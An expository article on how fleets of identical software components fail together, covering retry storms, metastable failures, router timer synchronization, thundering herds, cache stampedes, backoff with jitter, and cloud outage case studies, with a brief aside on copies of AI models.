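# Emergent coordination failures in large fleets of identical software components

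## Fleets of identical software and the ways they fail together

In large computer services, a fleet is a large number of machines or processes that run the same program and share some resources, such as a database or a network. Search engines, online shops, banks and cloud platforms all run on fleets, some with tens of thousands of machines. At any given moment a few of those machines are broken, and customers rarely notice. But occasionally an entire fleet stops doing useful work within minutes. Engineers sometimes trace the failure to a defect in every copy of the program, but in other cases they find that each copy correctly followed sensible instructions.

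### Why operators run copies

The obvious reason to run many copies of one program is that no single machine can answer everyone who visits a popular website. The operator installs the program on, say, a thousand machines, and another program, called a load balancer, passes each visit to one of them. If traffic doubles, the operator adds another thousand machines.

Identical copies can also replace one another when one fails. If each machine crashes twice a year, a fleet of 1,000 has five or six crashes a day. Preventing every crash would cost far more than tolerating them, and tolerating them is easy when machines are interchangeable. The load balancer sends visits to other machines while a fresh copy replaces the failed one. Uniformity keeps the cost of this low, since engineers have one program to test and any spare machine can serve as a replacement.

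This reasoning assumes that machines fail independently. If they did, a fleet of 1,000 machines that are each down 1% of the time would have about ten down on average, and the chance of finding fifty or more down at a given moment would be below one in a billion billion. Real fleets lose fifty machines at once, and sometimes all thousand, much more often than that, so something must be making the copies fail together.

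### One thousand web servers and one database

Suppose a thousand web servers run the same program, and each builds its pages by reading from one shared database. Each server sends the database eight requests a second, so the load on the database is 8,000 requests a second. The database can complete 10,000 a second, which is its capacity. Requests that arrive while it is busy wait in a queue, and the database takes them in order of arrival.

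*Avoiding overload in distributed systems by putting the smaller service in control*, an article by an Amazon engineer in the Amazon Builders' Library, describes large fleets that fetch their settings from service fleets often 100 or more times smaller. Normally the calls arrive at uncorrelated times and the small fleet can handle them. But a minor change in the environment can cause the callers to act together, and once the load passes a breaking point, the rate of useful work quickly drops to zero.

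Queues smooth out short bursts of requests, but they add delay. *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, gives the example of a server whose queue holds ten times as many requests as the server has threads, each of which handles one request at a time. If each request takes 100 milliseconds to process, a request that joins a full queue takes 1.1 seconds to finish, including one second of waiting.

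A web server can't wait forever for an answer to a request it has sent, because waiting ties up memory and connections. Programmers therefore set a timeout, the longest a program will wait before treating a request as failed. The right length is hard to choose. Google gives the example of a service with 1,000 threads that normally needs only 100 of them. If 5% of its requests never get an answer and the timeout is 100 seconds, those requests alone would occupy 5,000 threads. The service has only 1,000, so about 80% of all requests fail instead of 5%. Very short timeouts cause a different problem. Amazon Builders' Library's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes a system with a timeout of around 20 milliseconds. A newly started server needed longer than that to open a secure connection, so some requests timed out after each new deployment although nothing was broken.

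After a timeout, the client can retry, meaning it sends the request again. This is usually a good idea because, as the Amazon Builders' Library explains, most failures in such systems are partial or brief, and a second attempt often succeeds.

Much of this subject depends on goodput, the rate at which a system completes useful work, as opposed to all the work it performs. In *Using load shedding to avoid overload*, Yanacek counts a request toward goodput only if the server handles it without errors and fast enough for the client to use the response. An engineer writing for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, compares the difference to a kitchen that keeps cooking from its stack of tickets after the customers have left, so the cooks are as busy as ever but feed nobody.

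Now let the database pause for three seconds, and leave retries out for the moment. During the pause 24,000 requests pile up. When the database resumes, it completes 10,000 requests a second while 8,000 new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by only 2,000 a second. A request sent t seconds after the start of the pause waits

3 − 0.2t seconds

for its answer, until the queue is empty at t = 15. With a timeout of one second, every request sent before t = 10 fails. That makes 80,000 failed requests. The database does process all of them, at full speed, between the third second and the eleventh, but by then no web server is waiting for the answers. So a pause of three seconds produces eleven seconds of zero goodput, and for eight of those seconds an engineer who looked only at the database would see it working flat out. Brooker, in *Metastability and Distributed Systems*, tells the same story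 about queues in general: throughput is great and goodput is zero.

The outcome changes if each web server resends a timed-out request once. While every request is timing out, the load is 16,000 requests a second, 6,000 more than the database can complete, so the queue grows and requests keep timing out. The overload continues long after the pause has ended, a condition that engineers call a metastable failure. Both calculations assume an unlimited queue served strictly in order of arrival. Careful designers avoid such queues, so a well-run service would produce less extreme numbers, but the same arithmetic applies.

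### Common-mode failures and interaction failures

If the operator installs a new version of the web-server program that crashes whenever it reads a date of 29 February, all thousand servers will crash on that day. This is a common-mode failure, in which many copies fail at the same time because they all contain the same defect or receive the same bad input. An engineer could have found the defect by testing one server with that date. The other 999 copies don't cause the failure; they only increase the damage, as in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update to a security program crashed Windows machines around the world.

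The retry example is a different kind of failure, an interaction failure, which arises from how components affect each other and cannot be found by examining any single component. A web server examined alone waits a second, tries once more and then stops. The database, examined alone, completes its 10,000 requests a second in the right order. Each would pass any reasonable test on its own, but their combined actions cause harm.

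Retrying a failed request is a good rule for each copy on its own. Amazon Builders' Library calls retries "selfish" because a client that retries uses more of the server's time to improve its own chance of success. The extra load is negligible when failures are rare, but when overload is causing the failures, retries make them worse. The article adds that there is almost no way to coordinate all the clients so that together they retry the right amount. A client cannot tell whether overload caused a failure if its only information is a timeout.

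*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the structural flaws behind metastable failures more generally, as "sins of composition". Each component responds to a disturbance by acting to restore its own normal condition, which disturbs the others and makes them respond in turn. In the example, the web servers work to build their pages and the database works to clear its queue, and both aims are reasonable. The paper's account covers only failures that sustain themselves, but some interaction failures do not. The three-second pause without retries was a mild interaction failure, since the database wasted eight seconds on abandoned requests, but the problem cleared up without intervention.

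Interaction failures can also occur between different programs. *Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) examines such failures in systems that each behave correctly by their own specifications. In one case, Flink, a program for processing streams of data, needed containers (isolated slots for running its work) from YARN, a program that allocates a cluster's resources. Flink repeated its request every 500 milliseconds, but when it needed many containers, YARN took longer than that to allocate them. Flink therefore requested all the outstanding containers again, plus more, until the total passed 4,000 and YARN was overloaded. Flink's programmers had assumed that YARN would respond within 500 milliseconds, which YARN's programmers had never guaranteed.

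Mismatches of that kind are less likely among copies of one program, because they share a single set of assumptions. But copies also tend to do the same thing, often at the same moment, a weakness that Flink and YARN don't have. If one web server doubles its requests, it adds eight a second, which has little effect on the database, but if a thousand servers do so together, they add 8,000 a second.

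Common-mode defects and interaction failures need different precautions. Thorough testing of one copy can catch a common-mode defect before it spreads. The same copy will pass its tests despite an interaction failure, because no line of its code is defective. Engineers instead have to change a rule that works well for each copy but causes problems when all of them follow it.

### Outages that combine both

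Real outages often combine more than one kind of failure. Google's list of triggers for collective failure includes the "query of death", a request whose contents crash the process that handles it, and the release of a new program version or configuration to many copies at once. Either can take down part of a fleet through a common-mode failure. The surviving copies then take on the work of the failed ones and may crash from overload, even though the original defect never affected them.

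This second stage can be much harder to end than the first. In Google's example, a service is healthy at 10,000 requests a second and begins to crash at 11,000. Reducing the load to 9,000 will almost certainly not save it, because by then most of the servers are down or restarting, and each one that comes back receives too many requests and crashes again. If only a tenth of the servers are healthy, the load has to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service can recover. Fixing the original defect at this point would not by itself end the outage.

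An interaction failure can also turn into a common-mode one. Google warns that code a service rarely runs often doesn't work, and emergency-handling code is rarely run. Overload can send every copy into that code at once, where they all hit the same latent bug.

Some evidence suggests that mixtures of the two families are common. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched public incident reports for overloads that persisted after their cause had gone. They attributed around 45% of the triggers to engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, faulty releases and previously undetected bugs. This figure is an imperfect measure of overlap between the families, because a bug can start an overload without being present in every copy, and public reports often lack detail. Still, it fits a pattern in which an ordinary mistake starts the overload and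 an interaction prolongs it.

### What "identical" means

So far "identical" has had several meanings. Copies can share their code, which is the usual meaning. They can share a configuration, the file that sets which database each copy uses and how long it waits. They can receive the same input, as when a load balancer sends a query of death to one server after another and each one crashes. And they can be in the same state, with the same contents in memory and timers that started at the same instant.

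Software components can be identical in some respects and different in others. A thousand servers with the same code and settings may cause no trouble for years because their timers are spread out and their requests arrive evenly. If they all restart together, their states match as well as their code. Their caches (local stores of recent answers) are all empty, so requests that each server would normally answer by itself go to the database. Two different programs can also fail together if both read the same corrupted file and neither checks it. Knowing that a fleet is "identical" is therefore not enough to predict how it will fail. Engineers also need to know exactly what the copies have in common at the moment of the failure. Those who want to keep the advantages of a single program can often make some other property differ.

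### Friction

In *On War*, Clausewitz wrote that "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult". He called the small difficulties that accumulate and separate real war from war on paper "friction". He attributed some of it to chance and bad weather, and some to the individuals who make up an army. Any one of them can cause delay, and danger and exhaustion make them even less reliable.

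Copies of an AI model have the same weights (the numbers set by training) but run separately, each with its own context. Some people expect such copies to avoid the part of Clausewitz's friction that comes from human differences and misunderstanding. Machines would still break and messages would still go missing, but the copies would have no careers to protect from one another, and each would presumably find the others' reasoning familiar. How much this would help depends on how much of the trouble in large organizations comes from the people in them. Fleets of identical software have no egos, fatigue or rival loyalties, so their failures are evidence of whether friction can arise without these.

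## How independent timers fall into step

Many routers, the machines that pass packets between networks, regularly send their neighbors a message listing the destinations they can reach. Repeating the message keeps every router's list up to date even if some messages are lost. Network designers usually assumed that these messages would be spread evenly over time, since the routers are separate machines started at different times. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) describes a case from 1988 in which this assumption failed. Each router on a DECnet network at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory sent a message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, all the routers were sending at the same time, although they were not programmed to.

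### Packet losses every 90 seconds

When messages arrive together, a router may have to stop other work to process them. In May 1992 Floyd and Jacobson sent pings (small test packets that the receiver returns) from Berkeley and other sites to destinations across the internet, in series of a thousand at about one a second. Every series to Harvard or MIT lost at least 3% of its packets, whatever the time of day. In the series they analyzed, the losses came every 90 seconds. They traced these losses to the core routers of NEARnet, an academic network in New England. Those routers exchanged routing messages every 90 seconds and could not forward other packets while they processed a large routing message.

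Routing messages caused the losses on NEARnet, but there was no direct evidence that the routers were sending them in step. Floyd and Jacobson (1993) reported in a conference paper that the routers had synchronized, based on what the network's manager told them, but the 1994 version withdrew the claim. An audio broadcast of a workshop in December 1992 lost 50 to 85% of its packets for several seconds in every 30. Thirty seconds is the standard interval of another routing protocol, RIP, but nobody knew whether synchronization played a part. The clear cases of harm therefore come from networks where synchronization was only suspected, unlike at Berkeley, where it was clearly observed.

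### How two routers become synchronized

To explain the Berkeley case, Floyd and Jacobson built what they call the Periodic Messages model. Its central rule is that a router sets the timer for its next message only after it has sent the current one and processed any messages that arrived in the meantime. The model has three main quantities:

- Tp is the average length of the timer.
- Tr is the random component. Each time a router sets its timer, it picks a length at random between Tp − Tr and Tp + Tr. The randomness may be an unavoidable variation in the machine's speed, or the programmer may have added it on purpose.
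- Tc is the time a router needs to prepare and send its own message, or to process one from another router.

Most of the simulations use 20 routers that all hear one another, with Tp = 121 seconds and Tc = 0.11 seconds. Tc was a rough guess and did not come from measurements of a real network.

Suppose router A's timer runs out. A starts preparing its message, which takes 0.11 seconds, and B starts processing it. If B's timer runs out 0.05 seconds later, B must also prepare a message, and A must process that message before it can set its timer again. Each router then has 0.22 seconds of work in total, starting from when A's timer ran out. They finish and set their timers at the same time, which removes the 0.05-second gap between them.

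If B's timer had run out a minute later, A would have processed B's message while its own timer was already running, and the message would not have changed A's schedule. The routers influence each other only when they send at nearly the same moment. Physicists call this weak coupling. In the seventeenth century Huygens observed it in two pendulum clocks on the same wall, which kept time with each other because of vibrations too small to notice.

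### How clusters grow and break up

A group of routers that set their timers at the same moment is called a cluster. In a cluster of i routers, each has to handle i messages before setting its timer, which takes i × Tc. A router on its own takes only Tc. The cluster therefore falls behind by (i − 1)Tc in each round. Part of this is offset because the cluster's next round begins when the first of its i timers runs out, and the shortest of several random times is usually shorter than average. On balance, a cluster drifts later than a lone router by

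(i − 1)Tc − Tr(i − 1)/(i + 1)

seconds per round. With Tr = 0.1 seconds, a cluster of ten drifts by about 0.91 seconds. The ten routers send every 122.02 seconds on average, while a lone router sends every 121.11 seconds. Sooner or later the cluster's messages coincide with those of the next router, which then joins the cluster. A larger cluster drifts faster, so it meets other routers more often.

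Randomness works against this. The cluster loses a member if one timer runs out more than Tc before all the others, because that router can send its message and set its timer before it hears from anyone else. The chance of this in a given round is approximately

(1 − Tc/(2Tr))^i.

For the cluster of ten, this is 0.45 to the tenth power, or about 0.03%. If Tr is less than half of Tc, no two timers in a cluster can run out that far apart, so clusters never break up.

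To find the chance that a cluster grows, Floyd and Jacobson treat the gap to the next router as random, with an average of Tp/(N − i + 1), where N is the number of routers. With 20 routers and Tr = 0.1 seconds, their formulas give these results:

| Routers in the cluster | Drift per round | Chance of gaining a router | Chance of losing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 s | 1.2% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.17 s | 2.5% | 9.1% |
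| 4 | 0.27 s | 3.7% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 0.37 s | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 0.91 s | 7.9% | 0.03% |

A cluster of two routers is far more likely to split than to grow, but a cluster of five or more is more likely to grow. A cluster of ten gains a member about every 25 minutes and loses one about every four days. All the routers therefore synchronize only if one cluster happens to grow past four or five members. Two simulations with these settings, which differed only in their random numbers, were consistent with this. In one, all 20 routers synchronized within just over a day of simulated time. In the other, clusters of up to five formed occasionally but always broke up.

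With more randomness, where Tr is ten times Tc (1.1 seconds), the cluster of ten has a 60% chance of losing a member in each round. Its drift falls to 0.09 seconds, so it has less than a 1% chance of gaining one.

### The starting state and the threshold

Floyd and Jacobson also ran simulations of up to 115 days with different amounts of randomness. Some runs started with the routers' messages spread out and others with all of them in step.

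| Tr | Start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 Tc | spread out | synchronized after 498 rounds (17 hours) |
| 1.0 Tc | spread out | synchronized after 7,798 rounds (11 days) |
| 1.4 Tc | spread out | no synchronization in 115 days |
| 2.3 Tc | in step | still in step after 115 days |
| 2.5 Tc | in step | separated after 4,791 rounds (7 days) |
| 2.8 Tc | in step | separated after 300 rounds (10 hours) |

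Each row is a single run, so the exact times depend on chance. But the middle rows suggest a range in which a network stays as it started for a very long time. Such a network could work well for months, lose power once, and then remain synchronized for months because all the routers restarted together. A broken link could have the same effect, because in many routing protocols a router that detects a change immediately sends a message, which prompts its neighbors to do the same.

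Whether a network synchronizes depends on the number of routers as well as the amount of randomness, Tr. Floyd and Jacobson used their formulas to estimate the fraction of time a network would be synchronized in the long run. Adding one or two routers can raise that fraction from almost zero to almost one. The jump comes at nine routers when Tr is 0.11 seconds and at 22 when Tr is 0.30 seconds. They write that adding a single router can "convert a completely unsynchronized traffic stream into a completely synchronized one".

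The jump is so abrupt because small effects multiply. An extra router narrows the gaps between the others, so a cluster of any size is slightly more likely to grow, while its chance of losing a member stays the same. A cluster must pass through every size in turn to reach full synchrony, so these slight improvements compound.

These thresholds are approximate. The formulas assume that a cluster changes by only one router at a time, and the average times they predict are two or three times as long as those in the simulations. Floyd and Jacobson call their analysis "explanatory rather than predictive", meaning that it explains why a threshold exists but can't be used to locate it exactly. A network that has crossed its threshold may also take months to change. Tests can miss the problem, because an engineer who tried out a network well below the threshold would see evenly spread messages and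 have no reason to expect anything else from a larger network of the same routers.

The main simulations also omit delays between routers, so every router learns immediately when another begins to send. When Floyd and Jacobson added delays of 0.02 and 0.04 seconds, synchrony still developed, but more slowly. If the delay is longer than Tc, each router has already set its timer when the other's message arrives, and the coupling almost disappears. The simulations alone could not show that real machines behave this way, but Treese's preliminary experiments with computers running a similar algorithm on a shared network also produced synchrony.

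The layout of the network also matters. In a ring, every router has two neighbors and the same amount of work, so the routers can stay in step. In a star of five routers, the central one handles five messages per round and the others only two. Their rounds then differ in length by three times Tc, so they soon fall out of step. Synchrony is therefore most likely among routers in similar positions. For the same reason, it could arise among copies of a language model if each waited for messages from the others before starting its own timer.

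### How much randomness is enough

The simplest remedy is to make Tr larger, but Floyd and Jacobson found that it has to be surprisingly large. Routers at the research center Xerox PARC needed about 0.3 seconds to process a message with 300 routes, and Floyd and Jacobson conclude in their introduction that these routers would have to add at least a second of randomness. This is a little over three times Tc, slightly more than the amount that separated the simulated routers in ten hours. In later sections they give a safer rule, which is to make Tr at least ten times Tc, or three seconds at Xerox PARC. Clusters then break up quickly under a wide range of conditions.

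Both rules require the designer to know Tc, which grows with the number of routes and varies between machines. Floyd and Jacobson therefore also recommend setting Tr to half of Tp, which should prevent synchrony whatever the other values are. A router with a 30-second timer would then wait 15 to 45 seconds each time. The messages would be irregular, but the routers would still settle on the same routes.

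Another remedy is to restart the timer the moment it runs out, however busy the router is. This removes the coupling, so routers that start out of step should stay out of step. But routers that restart together will stay together, because nothing separates them. Engineers can also reduce the damage without preventing synchrony, as when new software let NEARnet's routers forward packets while processing routing messages. Floyd and Jacobson preferred to avoid synchrony, since it would give even well-designed routers a needless burst of work.

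Network engineers knew of the problem before anyone had analyzed it. The RIP standard of 1988, reproduced in Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *3.3. Timers*, warned that routers tend to synchronize when their workload affects their 30-second timers. It suggested adding a small random time but did not specify how much. *RIPng for IPv6* (Malkin and Minnear, 1997) cites Floyd and Jacobson and allows an offset of up to 15 seconds either way, half the period. *RIP Version 2* (Malkin, 1998) allows up to five seconds but adds that programmers might want more in light of the same research. By the rule of ten times Tc, five seconds is enough if a router can process a message in half a second. Both later standards accept a timer that ignores the router's workload, despite its weakness after a restart.

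The practice spread beyond routing. In RTP, a standard for sending live sound and video, each participant regularly reports on the quality of what it receives. *RTP* (Schulzrinne et al., 2003) varies the time between reports from 0.5 to 1.5 times its calculated value to avoid "unintended synchronization". It recommends this even for programs that handle only two-party calls, because many separate calls may share a network.

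### Other routes to synchrony

Unlike the routers at Berkeley, many processes synchronize because they respond to a common signal. Floyd and Jacobson cite measurements of DECnet traffic that peaked on the hour and the half hour, and of file transfers that peaked every hour because several users had programs that fetched the latest weather map from Colorado. These programs ran at the same time because they read the time from clocks that agreed, not because they affected one another.

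A shared bottleneck can have the same effect. TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, gradually sends faster until packets go missing and then slows down sharply. When several connections pass through one overloaded router, they can lose packets at about the same time. They then slow down and speed up together, so the router alternates between too much traffic and too little. Floyd and Jacobson's remedy was again to add randomness, this time to the router's choice of which packets to drop.

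A server can also synchronize its own clients. In the Sprite operating system, each client checked in with a file server every 30 seconds. In an early version, when the server came back after a failure or a busy period, a number of clients began their recovery procedures at the same time. Their timeouts then expired together, which delayed the recovery substantially. The routers took hours to drift into step, but the Sprite clients did so as soon as the server came back. Randomness would help here too, and programmers now commonly add it to the wait before a retry.

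## Many clients acting at the same moment: thundering herds

The Sprite clients formed what engineers call a thundering herd, in which many clients act on a shared resource at the same moment because one event triggered them all. Clients can form a herd just by running the same program and receiving the same signal, without influencing one another as the routers at Berkeley did.

Something as ordinary as a clock can make clients act at the same moment. The Amazon Builders' Library describes customers whose servers each sent a request at regular intervals, such as once a minute. These requests could cluster in the first few seconds of the minute, and daily jobs in the first few seconds after midnight. A thousand servers that each send one request a minute produce about 17 requests a second on average, but if they all send in the same second, the service needs capacity for 1,000. This spike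 isn't visible on a graph of requests per minute. When Amazon's engineers looked at the load second by second and worked with customers to spread it out, they could do the same work with fewer servers.

For scheduled jobs, Amazon gives each machine its own delay, which stays the same on every run. If the jobs still overload something, the overload follows a regular pattern, which makes the cause easier to find. So spreading out a herd doesn't require new random delays on each run, as long as the copies differ in some way.

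### Cache stampedes

Many herds begin at a cache. *Scaling Memcache at Facebook* (Nishtala, Fugal and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that handled over a billion requests a second. Its cache servers kept recent database results in memory, and loading one popular page required fetching an average of 521 items from them.

When a web server needs an item, it checks the cache. If the cache has no copy (a "miss"), the server queries the database and stores the result in the cache for other servers to use. When a user changes the item, a web server updates the database and deletes the cached copy so that nobody reads the old value.

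This works well until the item is very popular. Suppose web servers request one item 5,000 times a second, and a database query takes 20 milliseconds. A cache stampede then goes like this:

1. A user changes the item, and a web server deletes the cached copy.
2. The next web server to request the item gets a miss and queries the database.
3. Until the answer arrives 20 milliseconds later, every other request for the item also misses. That is about 100 requests, and each leads to the same query.
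4. The extra queries slow the database down. If a query now takes 200 milliseconds, about 1,000 requests miss before the first answer reaches the cache.
5. If users change the item often, another deletion soon starts the process again.

Whether a cached copy is deleted or expires after a set time, the database does the same work hundreds of times when once would be enough.

Facebook's remedy was the lease, a 64-bit token that gives one web server permission to refill the cache. After a miss, the cache server issues a token for the item, by default at most once every ten seconds. Other web servers that request the item in the meantime receive a notice to wait briefly and try again. The holder of the lease usually stores the value within a few milliseconds, so the others often find it when they retry. Some applications can skip the wait, because the cache server keeps deleted values for a short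 time and can return one marked as stale.

Nishtala and colleagues recorded every cache miss for a week on a set of items that were especially prone to herds. Leases cut the peak rate of database queries from these misses by 92%, from 17,000 a second to 1,300. The reduction across all of Facebook's traffic was presumably smaller, since they had picked the worst items. But Facebook bought enough databases to handle the peak, so lowering it saved money.

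A cache server failure can also cause a thundering herd, because all the server's items disappear at once. Facebook's automatic repairs took up to a few minutes, long enough for the extra queries to cause further failures. The company therefore set aside about 1% of its cache servers as a reserve called Gutter. A web server that got no reply from the usual cache server tried Gutter next. If the item was also missing there, the web server queried the database and stored the result in Gutter for later requests.

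### Exponential backoff

A lease depends on a working server that can choose one client and make the others wait. When the shared service itself is failing, clients have only their own rules to go by. The most common rule is exponential backoff, in which a client waits before repeating a failed request and doubles the wait after each failure, up to a cap:

wait = min(cap, base × 2^n)

Here n is the number of retries the client has already made. With a base of one second and a cap of 30 seconds, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds, then 30 seconds each time. Without the cap, the eleventh wait would be 17 minutes.

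Backoff can make a large difference to total load. *Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems*, from the University of Notre Dame, reports a test in which many clients submitted jobs to one queue. When the clients retried at fixed intervals, throughput fell to zero beyond about 400 clients. Throughput stayed high when they used a method modeled on Ethernet, which uses exponential backoff.

Exponential backoff does not separate clients that failed together. Suppose 1,000 clients time out at the same instant, and each waits one second before its first retry, then two, four and eight seconds before the next three. They all retry together after 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds, ignoring the time each request takes to fail. That is 4,000 requests in 15 seconds, an average of 267 a second. A server that can complete 500 requests a second could easily handle that average, but the requests arrive in four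 bursts of 1,000.

*Exponential Backoff and Jitter in Java*, an article by the software vendor Redisson, works through a similar case with 500 clients and concludes that the waves get further apart but never smaller. This is true only if every request in a wave fails. If the service completes some of them, the next wave will be smaller, but the remaining clients will still arrive together. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) also warns that simple backoff is not enough because all the clients may back off simultaneously.

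### Jitter

The remedy is jitter, a random amount added to a waiting time so that copies do not act together. Suppose clients wait without jitter and the server can complete five requests per 10-millisecond slot. If 1,000 clients return in one slot, they bring 200 times as many requests as the server can complete in that slot, and the last client waits two seconds for its answer. If clients time out after one second, half of them give up, wait the same time and return together.

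If each client instead picks a random moment in the next ten seconds, the requests are spread over 1,000 slots of 10 milliseconds, with an average of one request per slot. By chance, about 37% of the slots stay empty, and the busiest one usually gets five or six requests. The server handles these with almost no queue. The clients still send 1,000 requests, but the peak has fallen by more than 99%. However, the average client now waits five seconds before sending its request.

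*Jitter* (Brooker, 2015) gives a more general reason for using randomness. It prevents a system from systematically making the same mistake when it lacks the information to do the right thing. Brooker compares jitter to the noise that engineers add before rounding a signal. In one example, nine numbers between 1.0 and 1.4 all round down to 1, and the errors add up to 2.6. Adding random noise first makes some of the numbers round up, and the errors then add up to only −0.4. Clients in a herd similarly lack information about when the others will return.

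There are several ways to add jitter to exponential backoff. In the table, d is the wait under plain backoff, and the last column assumes a base of one second.

| Version | Rule | Possible waits when d is 8 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No jitter | d | exactly 8 s |
| Full jitter | random between 0 and d | 0 to 8 s |
| Equal jitter | half of d, plus a random amount up to the other half | 4 to 8 s |
| Decorrelated jitter | random between the base and three times the client's previous wait, up to the cap | 1 to 12 s, if the previous wait was 4 s |

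*Exponential Backoff And Jitter*, Brooker's post on an AWS blog, compares these versions in a simulation. *The default jitter*, a programmer's blog post, describes the set-up. Many clients start at the same time, and each tries to write to the same database row. When writes conflict, only one succeeds and the other clients must retry. The aim is to finish all the writes quickly with as few requests as possible. If the clients whose writes failed always retried at the same moment, each round would complete only one write, so 100 clients would need 100 rounds and 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 requests.

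Backoff without jitter was the "clear loser", needing more requests and more time than any version with jitter. According to tianpan.co's *The Thundering Herd Behind Your 429s* (2026), it was left out of the charts because it did so badly. Full jitter needed about a third as many requests as retrying without backoff, but took about 2.5 times as long. Equal jitter needed slightly more requests than full jitter and took much longer, probably because no client retries during the first half of each wait. The database sits idle for that time, and then the same number of clients retry in the remaining half.

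Decorrelated jitter is harder to rank. According to tianpan.co, full jitter is better when load and time both matter, and a programmer quoted in Lightrun's *Decorrelated jitter does not jitter well* found that the decorrelated version still produced spikes. Redisson argues that choosing among the three matters far less than having some jitter. That seems right, particularly because the simulation covers only one kind of contention.

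One drawback of full jitter is that some waits are close to zero. In a test reported in *The default jitter*, the fifth wait was 0.8 seconds, when plain backoff would have made it 16. In a large herd this is harmless, since few clients draw such a short wait. It could be a problem for a single server that needs a moment to restart, so Redisson's product uses equal jitter by default. A lone client gains little from any jitter because it has no other clients to collide with.

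Most programmers take their backoff from a library, so its default setting applies to every copy in the fleet. Most of AWS's libraries now support backoff with jitter in their standard retry behavior. Redisson examined the source code of several other Java libraries and found that Lettuce reconnects after 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on milliseconds, identically on every client, while Resilience4j retries after a fixed half second unless the programmer chooses otherwise. Redisson's own library has an old setting that still works but turns off both the doubling and the jitter without warning. Backoff code can also contain bugs, as AWS found in its 2021 outage, and AWS advises engineers to test that it works.

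### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Google Cloud failed around the world, along with Gmail, Google Meet and other Google products. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page kept by an affected customer, reproduces Google's full incident report. The failure began in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request is within the customer's quota and complies with other policies. Every region runs its own copies of the program, which read the policies from a regional table in Spanner, Google's database. Google replicates policy changes to all regions within seconds.

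On 29 May, Google added a new quota check to Service Control. Engineers released it one region at a time, but the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy arrived, and none did during the release. At about 10:45 Pacific time on 12 June, a policy with blank fields was inserted. Google's preliminary report attributed this to an automated update. The new code could not handle the blank fields, so Service Control crashed in every region, restarted and crashed again.

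This was a common-mode failure. The engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within 40 minutes they had used the new check's off switch to disable it everywhere. Smaller regions began to recover first.

In larger regions such as us-central1, in Iowa, the restarting copies of Service Control then overloaded the Spanner table they all depended on. This "herd effect", as Google calls it, happened because Service Control lacked "the appropriate randomized exponential backoff". Engineers had to limit how fast new copies started and send some traffic to databases elsewhere. Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about two hours and 40 minutes.

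Google (2025) gave slightly different times in its preliminary report. It put the start at 10:49, recovery in all regions except us-central1 at 12:48, and the end at 13:49. By that timeline, the overload delayed recovery in us-central1 by about an hour. Some products took longer to clear their backlogs, and Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) lists the incident as open for almost seven and a half hours. The outage had also disabled Google's status page, so customers got no public notice until about an hour after the crashes began.

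To address the defect, Google promised to make Service Control "fail open", meaning requests would go through unchecked if the check itself broke. It also promised to spread global data gradually, leaving time to detect errors, and to put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default. To address the thundering herd, it promised to audit its systems for randomized exponential backoff. Google's own chapter on cascading failures, which Redisson quotes, had already warned that retries without randomness can synchronize and amplify themselves.

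Jitter cannot make up for a shortage of capacity, though. On 20 October 2026 one of the zones in Google's London region lost power. Google Cloud (2026) reports that nine minutes later automatic systems began moving work to the neighboring zones, which soon ran short of capacity. Google lists these "instantaneous demand surges" as one of the two main causes of trouble outside the failed zone. Spreading the moves over a few minutes would have softened the surge, but the neighboring zones would still have had too few machines. Once power and storage were back, engineers let traffic return to the zone gradually.

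## Overload that outlasts its cause: retry storms and metastable failures

Backoff and jitter spread retries over time, but they don't stop clients from sending them. In a retry storm, repeated requests supply much of the load that makes requests fail, which can keep a service down for hours after the original problem is gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) placed retry storms in a wider class of metastable failures, in which a temporary event starts the failure and a feedback loop sustains it. They described these failures as much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. According to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), metastable failures are rare overall but a surprisingly common cause of widely reported cloud outages.

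### Stable, vulnerable and metastable states

A system in the stable state has a low enough load to recover from any temporary overload. In the vulnerable state, it handles its normal load, but a large enough shock can put it into the metastable failure state, where it stays overloaded and its goodput is very low.

The shock is called the trigger, and the feedback loop that keeps the system from recovering is called the sustaining effect. Bronson and colleagues, quoted by Brooker, treat the loop as the root cause because many triggers can start it. Fixing only the latest trigger leaves the system vulnerable to the others.

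Huang and colleagues extended this framework after reading public incident reports. A trigger can raise the load, as when a celebrity posts a baby picture, or it can lower the capacity, as when a rack of machines fails. The sustaining effect can also work in two ways, by creating extra work or by keeping capacity low. That gives four combinations:

| Trigger | Loop that creates extra work | Loop that keeps capacity low |
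|---|---|---|
| Load rises | Spotify, 2013: retries added to a surge of requests | Twitter: long queues slowed the servers down |
| Capacity falls | A database briefly loses processor time, and retries keep it overloaded | A cache loses its contents, and timeouts prevent it from refilling |

Huang and colleagues also give a formula for the boundary between the stable and vulnerable states:

stable threshold = normal capacity / (largest increase in work × largest loss of capacity)

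Both terms in the brackets are multipliers, so a loop that can double the work counts as 2. Suppose a server can complete 300 requests a second and its clients retry once. Retries can at most double the load, so the threshold is 150 requests a second if nothing reduces the server's capacity. With two retries, it is 100. If clients retry forever, the threshold is zero and the system has no stable state.

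Below the threshold, no temporary trigger can cause a metastable failure. One Apache Cassandra database cluster normally used only 10 to 30% of its capacity, and it recovered from a severe overload by itself once the trigger had gone. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on the trigger's size and duration.

### Why operators choose the vulnerable state

Most operators run their systems above the threshold because it is far cheaper. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache that answers 90% of requests, the system can support 3,000 requests a second, because only 300 of them reach the database.

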